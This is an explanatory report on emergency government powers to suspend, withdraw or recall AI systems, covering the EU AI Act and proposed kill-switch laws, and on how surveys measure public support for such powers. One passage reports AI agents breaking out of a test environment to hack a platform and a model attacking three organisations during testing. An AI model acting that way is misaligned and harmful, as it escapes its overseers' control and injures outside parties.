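# Public Acceptance of Emergency Government Powers to Suspend, Recall or Restrict AI Systems

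## What it means for a government to suspend, recall or restrict an AI system

An emergency power over artificial intelligence legally allows a government to act against an AI system it considers seriously dangerous before the usual procedure is complete. Officials might order a company to stop offering a chatbot for a month, to disable copies that customers already use, or to cut off only one group of users. The press tends to call all of this a "kill switch", a term for both a technical means of shutting a system down and a government's power to order its use.

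These powers are new. The European Union's authority over the most capable general-purpose models became enforceable only in August 2026. Members of the US Congress have introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, and British lawmakers have proposed similar amendments. In 2026, Claude Fable 5, a model from the American developer Anthropic, became the target of an actual order. Very few people have lived under such an order, so most evidence about public attitudes comes from surveys on powers that respondents have to imagine. Someone who tells a pollster that governments should be able to "shut down" dangerous AI could mean anything from a weekend's outage to a permanent ban, so the terms need precise definitions.

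### Suspension, withdrawal, recall, restriction

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, has the most exact wording in force. Article 3 defines a recall as any measure aimed at returning an AI system that deployers already have to its provider, taking it out of service or "disabling the use" of it. A withdrawal aims to stop "an AI system in the supply chain being made available on the market". Both ideas come from product safety law, where a faulty product such as a toaster goes back to the shop. With software there is usually nothing to send back, so a recall mostly means disabling the system's use.

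The definition of recall has two gaps when applied to chatbots. The Act defines a deployer as a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, excluding personal, non-professional use. Read literally, a recall therefore covers the systems that firms, hospitals and public offices use, but not the same chatbot used at home. A company that disabled a product for its business customers would be unlikely to leave it running for everyone else, but the text leaves this unclear. The definition of recall also covers only AI systems, the products that people use. The Act distinguishes these from general-purpose AI models, the trained programs underneath, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into their own products. An order against a model could therefore disable many products whose makers had done nothing wrong.

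Article 3 of the EU AI Act does not define suspension or restriction. In ordinary use, a suspension is an order to temporarily stop offering or using a system, and a restriction limits who may use it, where, or for what, while it stays in operation. The Act mostly refers to restricting the supply of a system or model in the European market, which includes free products if the supplier acts commercially.

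### Who can give the order in the European Union

In the EU, the national market surveillance authorities that police unsafe products hold the power to restrict, withdraw or recall most AI systems. Under Article 79 of the EU AI Act, an authority with sufficient reason to think that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights first evaluates it against the Act's requirements. If the system fails, the authority must promptly tell the operator to fix, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. Only if the operator does not act can the authority itself provisionally ban or restrict the system on the national market, withdraw it, or recall it. The authority then notifies the European Commission and the other member states, and passes on the operator's counter-arguments. If nobody objects within three months, the measure counts as justified. For practices that the Act bans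 outright, such as certain kinds of manipulation, the period is 30 days.

These powers are only partly in force. One of the failings listed in Article 79 is a high-risk system's breach of the Act's requirements for such systems, which do not yet apply. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), lawmakers postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems inside regulated products. Once they apply, Article 82 will let an authority demand corrective measures for a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk.

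The Commission itself supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office. The AI Office also oversees products made by the same company as the underlying model, as Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains, and these include the best-known chatbots. Article 93 lets the Commission request, where "necessary and appropriate", that a provider comply with its duties, take measures to reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, but it need not. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk (a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models), the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.

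The Act lets the Commission fine a provider that ignores a request up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* reports. Oddly, the Act sets the loosest condition for the harshest measures. Before demanding risk-reducing measures, the Commission must carry out an evaluation under Article 92, for which it can appoint independent experts and ask for access to the model. That evaluation must raise "serious and substantiated concern". Article 93 sets no such requirement for restriction, withdrawal or recall.

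The Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026. The one large exception is models that were on the market before August 2025, for which full enforcement starts in August 2027, according to PPC Land. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* points out that the delay to the high-risk rules does not affect these powers. However, Lawfare also cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

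So far the Commission has only requested information. It sent its first formal requests in late August (on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, on the 29th according to Mondaq). Some concerned safety, outside testing and monitoring after release; others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Earlier that summer, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) from OpenAI had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic had disclosed that its Claude model attacked three organisations during testing. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that "in extreme cases" the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern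 mit Modell-Rückruf* that this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with particular incidents.

The Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic again in the autumn. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. A regulator that learns of an escape this way will struggle to act at once, whatever its legal powers. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January, and that a spokesperson described requests for information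 as the only step so far.

Bloomberg's unnamed sources also raise a legal difficulty. The Act exempts research, and these incidents happened during testing. The Commission could treat them as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, but that argument is untried. A recall is also poorly suited to a model that was never released to the public.

### What an order does to a hosted model, an app and an open-weight model

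Most people use AI as a hosted service, in which the model runs in a data centre that receives the user's words and sends back an answer. The company providing the service keeps the model's weights (the numbers produced by training that define the model) on computers it owns or rents. A government can therefore direct an order against a hosted model mainly to that company, which can comply quickly.

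A government can also restrict an AI system without shutting it down. The AI Kill Switch Act would require large developers to be able to stop a model from processing new requests, limit or end access for users, block suspicious accounts, cut the model's computing power, disable single capabilities, or shut the model down entirely, according to Anadolu, the Turkish news agency. Developers might also have to move dependent services to an earlier version. The company, not the government, would carry out the order, and it would have to preserve the model's weights, which would allow it to bring the model back after a suspension. A company can block connections from one country, but users there can get around the block by routing their connections through another.

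If a government orders Apple or Google to remove an app from its store, nobody in that country can newly install it from there, and updates normally stop, but the app stays on phones that already have it. Most chatbot apps connect to a model on remote servers, so they keep working until the company cuts the connection, and the website may keep working too. In the Act's terms, removal from a store is a withdrawal. It becomes something like a recall only when a second order covers the servers.

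Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware without the developer's permission, so shutting down the developer's servers would not stop its use. A government can order the developer and sharing platforms to take the files down, and forbid cloud companies and other businesses to offer the model. These steps make the model harder to find and riskier to use commercially, but they do not affect a copy on a private hard drive or a modified version under another name in another country. Of the Act's three routes to a recall, a return to the provider is meaningless for such a model, the developer cannot disable the copies, and taking the model out of service depends on each holder acting separately.

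TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful* quotes Andrellos Mitchell, an attorney, who argues that a kill switch "assumes a central point of control that AI deployment does not have". That seems right for open-weight models, but it goes too far as a claim about AI in general. A company that serves a model from its own computers is a central point of control, at least until somebody steals or leaks the weights.

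### What makes a power an emergency power

Many regulators can eventually order a product off the market. An emergency power lets them act within hours or days, before a court or another body reviews the decision. Because this is considerable power, laws that grant it usually include limits. A trigger defines in advance the danger that must exist before the regulator may act, and an end date makes the order lapse unless it is renewed.

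The EU's powers fit this description only in part. Article 79 gives an operator up to three working weeks before the state steps in, which is slow for an emergency. The state's provisional measures then take effect while other governments can still object. Article 93 could be faster. Procedural rules on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, leave the Commission free to request measures before it opens formal proceedings, and the right to be heard in those rules concerns fines. Yet Article 93 has no trigger beyond "necessary and appropriate", and neither article sets an end date, though a national authority must at least report how long its measure will last. These seem better described as enforcement powers that officials could use quickly, though how quickly has not been tested.

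Ryoji Morii, a company founder whom TechRound also quotes, points out that concentrating emergency authority too much invites political or commercial abuse, while spreading it too widely makes it useless when it is needed. Reviewing an order before it takes effect, for instance, protects against vindictive orders but also gives a dangerous system more time to run.

If AI systems need a licence before release, no company may offer one until an authority approves it, so official hesitation hurts the developer and people waiting for the product. An emergency power leaves companies free to release systems and lets the state intervene later, when users may already depend on what it takes away. The EU has not adopted licensing for general-purpose models. The European Commission explains that providers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, and must assess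 and reduce the model's risks, but do not need the Commission's permission.

Unlike an emergency order, a pause halts the development of more advanced AI, usually across a whole industry, and leaves existing products alone. Support for one is weak evidence of support for the other. A person might want a pause but oppose emergency orders for fear of losing a tool she uses every day, or want emergency orders because she thinks they make a pause unnecessary.

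### What "acceptance" means, and how surveys measure it

People can accept a power in principle, meaning they think a government ought to have it. Political scientists call this diffuse support. Specific support is approval of a particular order, issued by a particular minister against a particular product, for the reasons given at the time. A person can easily have one kind of support without the other. Someone may favour the power for years and then resent its first use because it removed the program she works with, or because she suspects the minister of acting on a grudge.

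Compliance is behaviour, and people can comply with an order without approving of it. When a company switches off a hosted model, its users have no alternative except to disguise their location or move to a rival product, so the main question is whether the company obeys, stalls or sues. An order to stop using an open-weight model works only to the extent that thousands of separate people choose to follow it. The same level of public approval could therefore accompany almost complete compliance for a hosted model and very little for an open-weight one.

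Surveys mostly measure general support, and the form of the question affects the answer. Respondents tend to agree with a statement whatever it says (acquiescence), so asking only "Do you agree that the government should be able to switch off dangerous AI?" probably overstates support for the power. A forced-choice question avoids this by making respondents pick between two options, such as a power to shut a system down at once and a rule that a court must approve first. The result then depends on how fairly the pollster words each option.

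In a conjoint experiment, researchers show people pairs of policies whose features vary at random, such as who gives the order, what triggers it and how long it lasts, and ask which policy they prefer. From many such choices, the researchers can estimate how much each feature matters, even to respondents who could not have explained their own preferences. The policies are hypothetical, so respondents who pick the stricter one don't lose access to anything.

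## How many people support a power to stop dangerous AI

Few surveys ask about a power to stop an AI system. Three do, two in Britain and one in the United States, and they find support of between 85% and 89%. The surveys asked about different things, and the American question does not mention the government, so together the figures do not show that almost nine in ten people would let the government switch off a dangerous AI.

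### The two British surveys

The better of the British surveys appears in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?*. The institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, ran it with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. The National Centre for Social Research (NatCen) did the fieldwork between 25 October and 24 November 2024. NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* reports that 3,513 of the 5,650 people invited took part, 222 of them by telephone. They came from a random-probability panel, whose members NatCen picked by chance and asked to join, whereas people sign themselves up for most online polls. The response rate of 62% is high, although it counts only people who had already agreed to be on the panel.

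The researchers included extra people on low incomes, people with few digital skills, and Black and Asian people. They then weighted the sample to match the adult population, so each answer from an overrepresented group counted for less.

The Ada Lovelace Institute reports that 88% of respondents thought it important for the government or independent regulators, and not just private companies, to have the power to stop the use of harmful AI products. The survey also asked about powers to monitor risks, set safety standards and obtain safety information from developers. Before these questions, respondents had read a short definition of AI and given their views on eight uses of it, including cancer scans, welfare assessments, driverless cars and chatbots, so some may have been thinking of a faulty welfare tool rather than a frontier model.

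The institute words this power in two ways. In its list of the four powers, regulators can "stop the use of an AI product if it causes harm". In its report of the result, they can stop a product "deemed to pose a risk of serious harm to the public". The difference matters for an emergency power because officials who act on a risk are relying on a forecast, which could be wrong. Few people would want a company to go on selling a product that has already caused harm, but someone who had that case in mind has not necessarily approved an order issued before any harm occurs.

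More than 75% of respondents said it was "very important" for public bodies to have such powers, and few answered "don't know". The institute chose the four powers because the government was considering an AI bill. At the time, British regulators had no general legal power to restrict the sale of AI products, outside narrow areas such as medical devices.

A year later the institute polled 1,928 UK adults on regulation alone. Parker (2025), in *Great (public) expectations*, reports that 89% supported letting government or regulators halt the use and distribution of tools found to cause harm, and 85% supported a power to remove harmful tools from public access. Hersey (2025), in *UK public wants independent AI regulation and regulator, survey indicates*, reported that the results came out a day after the technology minister had in effect dismissed a general AI bill.

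Halting use and distribution is close to a suspension, and removal from public access is closer to a withdrawal or recall. People may be slightly warier of taking away something already in use, but a four-point difference between two differently worded questions is weak evidence for that. Two of Parker's other figures are also 89%, but neither concerns this power. They are the share who think it important that AI is regulated independently and the share who agree that companies should not release AI products until they are proved safe, even if this slows things down.

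The difference between 88% in 2024 and 89% in 2025 is not evidence that support rose. The questions differ, and sampling error alone could produce a gap of nearly two points.

### The American "off switch" poll

The American figure comes from the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), which gives the full questionnaire and results of a poll of 1,007 likely voters. The institute, a research and polling organisation, ran the poll on 10 and 11 June 2026 using opt-in web panels, whose members volunteer to answer surveys. It weighted the answers by gender, race, education, age and 2024 presidential vote, and gave less weight to people who failed attention checks.

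On one question, 86% of respondents agreed that "There should be a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems", 6% disagreed and 9% were not sure (the figures add up to 101% because of rounding).

The statement does not specify who would control the off switch. Someone who wants OpenAI to be able to shut down its own model, but would not trust any president with that decision, could agree with it. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute's report on the poll, acknowledges that the poll specified no mechanism. It lists several things an off switch could mean, including control over the specialised chips that AI needs, cutting off access to a model, and cutting the power to a data centre. All of these could exist without any new government power.

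The order of the questions may also have raised support. Immediately before the off-switch question, respondents considered two statements about losing control of AI, for which an off switch is the obvious remedy. One was that "there is a serious risk of losing control of these systems" and that Congress should make sure somebody deals with it. The other was that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it.

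The same poll asked in eight ways about government oversight of advanced AI. Support was lower and varied more:

| Format | Proposal | For | Against | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree or disagree | Guaranteed off switch | 86% | 6% | 9% |
| Agree or disagree | Congress should address the risk of losing control | 84% | 7% | 10% |
| Agree or disagree | No smarter-than-human AI until companies can control it | 82% | 8% | 10% |
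| Forced choice | Mandatory safeguards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Forced choice | Focus on safety review, or on AI opportunity | 69% | 19% | 12% |
| Forced choice | Formal review before release, or light-touch oversight | 68% | 20% | 12% |
| Forced choice | Required review, or voluntary review | 65% | 22% | 14% |
| Forced choice | Government-led standards, or company-led standards | 62% | 24% | 14% |
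| Support or oppose, after arguments from both sides | Bill requiring safety tests before release | 71% | 13% | 16% |
| Support or oppose, after arguments from both sides | Formal safety review before release | 65% | 19% | 15% |
| Support or oppose, after arguments from both sides | Government testing for national security risks | 59% | 23% | 18% |

Support on the eight oversight questions ranges from 59% to 78%. These questions mostly concern rules and checks before a model's release, so they measure support for something closer to licensing than to an emergency power. The question on light-touch oversight is the most relevant. Only 20% chose that option, under which the government would rely mostly on companies to test their own models and would "step in mainly after problems occur". An emergency power is also a way of stepping in after problems occur, so this result may mean that most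 people would want one in addition to checks before release, not instead of them. However, respondents may have been rejecting companies testing themselves.

### What a margin of error of 4.2 points can support

The margin of error measures how far chance alone could move a poll's result from the figure the pollster would get by asking everybody. For a simple random sample at the usual 95% confidence level, it is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share giving a particular answer and n is the number of people polled. It is widest when p is one half, which for 1,007 people gives 1.96 × √(0.25/1,007), or about 3.1 percentage points.

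The AI Policy Institute states a margin of error of 4.2 points for its 1,007 interviews, which is larger than a simple random sample of that size would give, probably because of weighting. When a pollster reaches too few people from a group, each of their answers has to count for more, so one unusual respondent shifts the total further. Solving the margin formula for sample size gives n = 0.25 × (1.96/0.042)², or about 545. The 1,007 interviews therefore contain roughly as much information as 545 interviews from a simple random sample.

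Sampling error hardly affects the headline figure. At 86%, the margin shrinks to about 2.9 points, which gives a range of 83% to 89%. The 19-point gap between the highest and lowest of the eight oversight questions is also several times larger than sampling error could produce.

Comparisons between groups are much less precise, because each group is only part of the sample. On the off switch, 88% of Democrats, 86% of independents and 83% of Republicans agreed. The poll had about 339 Republicans and 350 Democrats. If weighting reduces each party's effective sample size by the same proportion as the whole sample's, the effective sample sizes are about 183 and 190. The margin of error on the difference between the parties is then 1.96 × √(0.88 × 0.12/190 + 0.83 × 0.17/183), or about 7 points. True support among Democrats could be anywhere from 12 points higher than among Republicans to 2 points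 lower.

The institute calls partisan differences on AI "negligible". That fairly describes the results on the off switch, but the sample is too small to rule out a real gap of 8 or 10 points. Among the 15 measures that the institute's report charts by party, the widest gap concerns limits on exporting AI technology to hostile countries, which 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats support. That gap barely exceeds its margin of error of about 9.5 points, and with 15 comparisons, one that size could easily occur by chance. The report calls it the widest partisan gap in the study, but the AI Policy Institute's own questionnaire shows wider ones. Asked to choose between no regulation and a temporary ban on building more powerful AI, 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans chose the ban, a 17-point gap that is well outside the margin of error.

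Support is lower among younger voters, with 74% of those aged 18 to 34 wanting the off switch, compared with 86% overall. The AI Policy Institute says that its smallest groups have roughly 200 respondents. If the youngest group is that small, older voters must average about 89% for the total to reach 86%. The gap would then be 15 points, which is too large to attribute to chance given a margin of error of about 9 points. Younger voters were also less worried about AI, with 41% more concerned than excited, compared with 73% of people aged 65 and over.

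The Ada Lovelace Institute found a similar age difference in Britain, where people aged 18 to 44 were more inclined to hold AI companies responsible for safety, while those over 55 preferred an independent regulator. Young adults may therefore be the group most likely to object to an actual order. But almost three quarters of young Americans agree with the off switch, so the difference is one of degree.

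In Britain, party may not be the most useful political division. Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence*, measured political orientation on two scales, left to right and libertarian to authoritarian, and concluded that it shapes how people see AI. The libertarian scale seems especially relevant to a power to stop dangerous AI, because people on both the left and the right can dislike officials switching things off.

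All of these margins assume that respondents were chosen at random, but members of an opt-in panel volunteer. People who volunteer for online surveys may be more comfortable with technology than their neighbours, for example, and weighting by age and education may not correct for that. The AI Policy Institute points to a 2023 test in which the polling company YouGov repeated some of the institute's questions and got similar results. This is mildly reassuring about the panel, though YouGov also surveys volunteers. Because YouGov used the same wording, the test can't show whether the wording influenced the answers.

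### Why these questions get such high figures

Agreeing with a statement takes less effort than finding fault with it, and respondents often assume that a pollster wouldn't offer them a silly one. All three statements about control in the American poll favour more of it, so anyone who agreed out of habit counts as a supporter three times. A pollster can test for this by giving half the sample the opposite statement, for instance that nobody should be able to switch off an AI system that millions of people use. If many people agreed with that too, the 86% would be much weaker evidence of support. The AI Policy Institute did not run this test on the off-switch statement.

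The poll gives a rough idea of how much question format matters. Support averages 84% across the three agree-or-disagree statements, 68% across the five forced choices, and 65% across the three questions that gave arguments from both sides. The difference of 16 to 19 points is not a reliable measure of the acquiescence effect, because the proposals also differ, and an off switch may be more popular than a review process.

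The British questions about importance have a different weakness. Respondents never have to rank the items, so they can call everything important. In an AP-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about eight in ten Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Parker's figures are also close together. The drastic power to halt harmful tools got 89%, while 82% backed a duty to report AI's economic costs, such as its use of energy.

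Respondents do not agree with everything, though. Only 38% in Parker's poll thought it was important to keep up with other countries on AI even if this means lighter rules. In the AP-NORC poll, about half rated promoting innovation as highly important, well below the figure for human control. These figures should be higher if most of the agreement came from a habit of saying yes. It seems more likely that this habit, along with wording that is easy to agree with, adds some points to a majority that would exist anyway.

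A bigger problem is probably that the question assumes the product "causes harm", which would be in dispute in a real emergency. The company would deny that its system was dangerous, outside experts would disagree, and officials would have to decide before anyone could be sure. The surveys measure whether people would let a regulator act when it is right, but show little about how much error they would accept.

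Support for an AI policy can stay very high even after people hear the case against it. The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland briefed 3,610 registered voters on several AI policies, with arguments for and against each one that experts on both sides had reviewed. More than eight in ten Republicans and Democrats still supported proposals to regulate deepfakes (realistic fake images, video and audio). It is harder to say whether support for a shutdown power would stay as high after the same process, because a ban on deepfakes takes nothing useful away from most people.

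### Pollsters who want regulation

The AI Policy Institute describes its work as independent research, but it also uses its polls to press for new laws. In its *New Polling*, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network refers to "our polling" and says that "we need AI legislation now". A sponsor with a goal can get a helpful result without falsifying anything, because it chooses the subjects, the wording, the order of the questions and the number that goes on the cover.

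The AI Policy Institute's report on the June poll begins with the 86% figure, which comes from the format most likely to overstate support, and gives the 59% figure later. According to one chart's heading, every oversight measure tested "clears 65%" among Republicans, but this is true only of the eight measures in that chart. In the institute's own questionnaire, 62% of Republicans supported required review and 61% supported government-led standards.

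The institute published every question and result, so readers can catch such problems. Many of its questions include the opponents' case, such as the risk of red tape or of slowing down American companies. Its overall picture also fits with that of an academic poll. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 86% support for independent safety standards for AI companies.

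The AI Policy Institute's claim that the parties agree looks more fragile. In May, Fox News (2026) polled 1,002 registered voters, drawn at random from a national voter file, on whether the United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries or act independently. Six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate, and six in ten Republicans wanted to act alone. A month later, the institute asked about shared international safety standards and found 55% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans in favour. The gap between the parties was roughly 20 points in the Fox News poll and 6 in the institute's. The institute had compared the standards to agreements on nuclear technology and aviation, and it let people answer "not sure", which 19% did. Americans may be more divided than its results suggest when they have to choose a side.

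The Ada Lovelace Institute also has a position on AI regulation. Parker, one of its associate directors, uses the 2025 poll to argue that AI should be "safe before sale". In the institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025), another associate director criticises the government for failing to legislate. The 2024 survey still deserves more confidence than the American poll because a separate research organisation selected the respondents at random and the institute released the questions and data. Parker's article only paraphrases the 2025 poll's questions about halting and removing tools, so it is harder to judge what people were agreeing to.

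### No poll on the actual proposals

No published poll appears to name the AI Kill Switch Act or either British proposal for a shutdown power. The Labour MP Alex Sobel has proposed letting a minister shut down data centres or AI systems that pose a catastrophic risk, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*. ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* reports that the Liberal Democrat Tim Clement-Jones has put forward a similar amendment in the House of Lords.

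The closest British poll questions are about the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. In Diffusion.Au's *UK AI Compass*, 78% of UK adults wanted it, or something similar, to have "real powers to make AI systems safe", which could mean fines or inspections as easily as a shutdown. According to Diffusion.Au's *UK Compass*, YouGov surveyed 2,911 adults in December 2025, with a margin of error of 2.7 points. An earlier YouGov poll for ControlAI, the campaign group behind Sobel's amendment, found 74% support for making the institute a regulator, according to ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025).

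Both results are about ten points below the Ada Lovelace figures. The samples and wording differ, so the gap may not be meaningful, but naming a body that many people have never heard of could plausibly reduce support somewhat. In the United States, Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports 68% in favour in the closest poll on a specific bill, but that bill would pause the development of advanced AI.

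These polls omit the details that lawmakers argue about. Sobel's proposal would require data centres to install equipment for switching systems off. Operators would get as much notice as possible and could challenge an order in the High Court. Support would probably be lower than 86% if a question described all this, named the minister and set out the objections. Judging by the range in the American poll, a majority might well still be in favour.

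### Britain, the United States and everywhere else

The British and American results are not strictly comparable. The British surveys covered adults living in the UK, including people who never vote, while the American poll covered only likely voters. British respondents were asked about regulators stopping products, and Americans were asked about an off switch without being told who would control it. The similarity between the two results, 88% and 86%, is therefore partly a coincidence.

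Britain and the United States differ sharply on a more concrete subject, the construction of data centres. *Բրիտանացիները չեն ցանկանում ԱՄՆ-ի ոճով տվյալների կենտրոնների պատերազմ … դեռևս* (2026), a report from London on the Armenian news site mitk.am, gives polling from both countries. In Britain 48% were in favour and 32% against, compared with 32% in favour and 46% against in the United States. A manager at the polling agency, PF Global, explained that Americans associate data centres with their electricity bills, whereas the British see them as a matter of national resilience. Two countries can therefore agree on a broad principle about AI and still react in opposite ways when it affects something they pay for or depend on.

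The companies affected by a shutdown order would also differ by country. An American order would fall mainly on American companies. In most other countries, the best-known chatbots come from abroad, so the government would be cutting its citizens off from a foreign service. People there may also worry about an order from Washington. ITPro cites a survey by Proton in which 74% of respondents feared losing access to cloud services, at a time when European firms were growing nervous about an American kill switch. Proton sells alternatives to American services, so it has a commercial interest in publishing such a figure. But the worry is reasonable, and a European manager could easily support giving Brussels a kill switch while fearing that Washington would use one.

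The British and American polls are a fair guide to how people in other wealthy democracies view the principle that someone should be able to stop a dangerous AI system, but a poor guide to who they think should have that power. The polls are a weaker guide still to opinion in countries whose governments have blocked websites or cut off the internet to silence protest, because people there may have good reason to think of censorship when a pollster mentions a power to remove harmful products.

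## How stated costs and alternatives change support

None of the questions behind the 86% to 89% figures mentioned what respondents might lose if a government stopped a dangerous AI system, or offered another way of dealing with it. Support for restraint usually falls when pollsters mention a downside or add a second option. In one poll, support for the same proposal was 63% against one alternative and 21% against another. However, most of the questions that include a downside or an alternative concern a pause in developing more advanced AI. The lower figures could reflect the stated downsides, or people could think a pause is a worse policy than stopping one dangerous system.

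### Slower, but not stopped

Most Americans think that AI is moving too fast. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% of adults called AI's development "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow", the Los Angeles Times reports. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from that year, in which between 55% and 77% said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The polls worded their questions differently, which probably explains much of the range.

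People who say AI is developing too fast may still want its benefits, and they do not necessarily support any particular policy. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, Labow (2026) reported that about eight in ten adults rated human control as highly important and about half rated innovation that way, so at least three in ten must have given both that rating. Slightly fewer than half gave it to competing with China. *What Americans think about the global AI race* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reported a similar share, 43%, who thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. An order against a popular American model could force these people to choose between aims that they could support together in the polls.

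The research firm Public First polled 2,064 American adults online for Politico between 13 and 15 September 2026 and asked them to choose between two options. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, a Romanian report on the poll, gives the options as pausing further development to reduce the risks, because AI is already good enough, or continuing it for "significant benefits". The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 48% chose the pause, 31% chose to continue and 22% didn't know.

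The first option combines two opinions, that today's AI is good enough and that development should pause. Someone who finds today's AI poor but still fears the next model has no option that fits well. Only 16% of Donald Trump's 2024 voters and 13% of Kamala Harris's didn't know, so the share among everyone else, mostly people who did not vote, must be well above 22%. Among respondents who chose an option, 61% wanted a pause.

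In the same poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Even if everyone who wanted a pause was in that group, 15% of Americans saw such a risk but did not choose a pause, which is almost a quarter of those who saw it. Some of them may have valued the benefits more, and others may have doubted that a pause would work, but the poll does not distinguish between these reasons.

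CBS News and YouGov polled 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, starting the day after Public First finished. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that very few wanted to stop AI completely and that more wanted it to slow down. CBS News gives competition as the main reason, since most respondents thought the United States needs AI to be competitive and must develop it faster than China. Most also expected medical and scientific breakthroughs. These are plausible reasons, but people can hold these beliefs and oppose a complete stop without one causing the other.

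The options offered probably explain most of the apparent contradiction between the two results, with nearly half of Americans in favour of a pause and hardly anyone in favour of stopping. YouGov let people say they wanted AI to go more slowly, but Public First's respondents had to choose between pausing and carrying on. A pause also sounds more temporary than a complete stop.

### The same ban against a different rival

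The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll of likely voters gives the clearest evidence of how the alternative offered affects support for a ban, because the institute kept the wording of two bans fixed and changed only the alternative. One ban would have made it illegal to build AI more powerful than today's until further research proved it safe. The other would have kept data centres out of the respondent's area.

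| Proposal | Alternative offered | For the ban | For the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI | No regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI | Mandatory guardrails | 21% | 66% |
| Ban on local data centres | Data centres with no AI-specific rules | 57% | 21% |
| Ban on local data centres | Data centres with AI guardrails | 38% | 47% |

At least 42% of voters therefore backed the ban on more powerful AI over no regulation but not over guardrails. Since 78% preferred guardrails to no regulation and 66% preferred them to the ban, at least 44% ranked guardrails above both. When guardrails replaced no regulation as the alternative, support for the ban fell from 73% to 26% among Democrats and from 56% to 18% among Republicans. The AI Policy Institute interprets the 63% support for the ban over no regulation as a rejection of unregulated AI more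 than a demand for prohibition, which seems right.

The AI Policy Institute's questionnaire made the guardrails option very attractive. That option requires models to have safeguards against extreme risks, including helping to make bioweapons and evading human control, so it appears to offer most of the safety of a ban without the delay. Someone who believes such safeguards work has little reason to prefer the ban, but whether they work is the main point in dispute. If respondents had been told that experts disagree about this, more than 21% would probably have chosen the ban.

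The ban on local data centres drew more support when set against guardrails, at 38%, even though those guardrails also included job protections such as worker retraining. A data centre near home can raise electricity bills and use up land, so residents may benefit from a ban. Costs can therefore raise or lower support for a restriction, depending on who bears them.

The obvious alternative to an emergency power is a slower or gentler order. A pollster could ask people to choose between an immediate shutdown and a deadline for the company to fix its system, as under Article 79 of the EU AI Act. Many of the 86% who want an off switch might prefer the deadline, but they might still support the shutdown power in case the company failed to act in time.

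### What happens when people hear both sides

The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland tries to find out what people think after hearing the arguments. Its researchers brief respondents, describe a proposal, and present arguments for and against it, usually alternating. Respondents rate how convincing they find each argument. The researchers then repeat the proposal and ask how acceptable it is, on a scale from 0 to 10 on which 5 means "just tolerable". They ask whether respondents favour or oppose it only after these steps.

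The Program for Public Consultation has run two such consultations on AI. The first, in February 2024, included 3,610 registered voters (*Nine Major Proposals for Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). The second, in July and August 2025, included 1,202 adults (*Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

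| Proposal | In favour, 2024 | In favour, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Government test before AI makes important decisions about people | 81% | 79% |
| Audits of such programs already in use, with compulsory fixes | 77% | 78% |
| Disclosure of how these programs were trained | 72% | 74% |
| Ban on deepfakes in political advertisements | 84% | 80% |
| Labels on public deepfakes | 83% | 80% |
| Treaty against weapons that fire without human control | 81% | 74% |
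| New federal agency for AI | 74% | not asked |
| International agency for large-scale AI | 77% | not asked |

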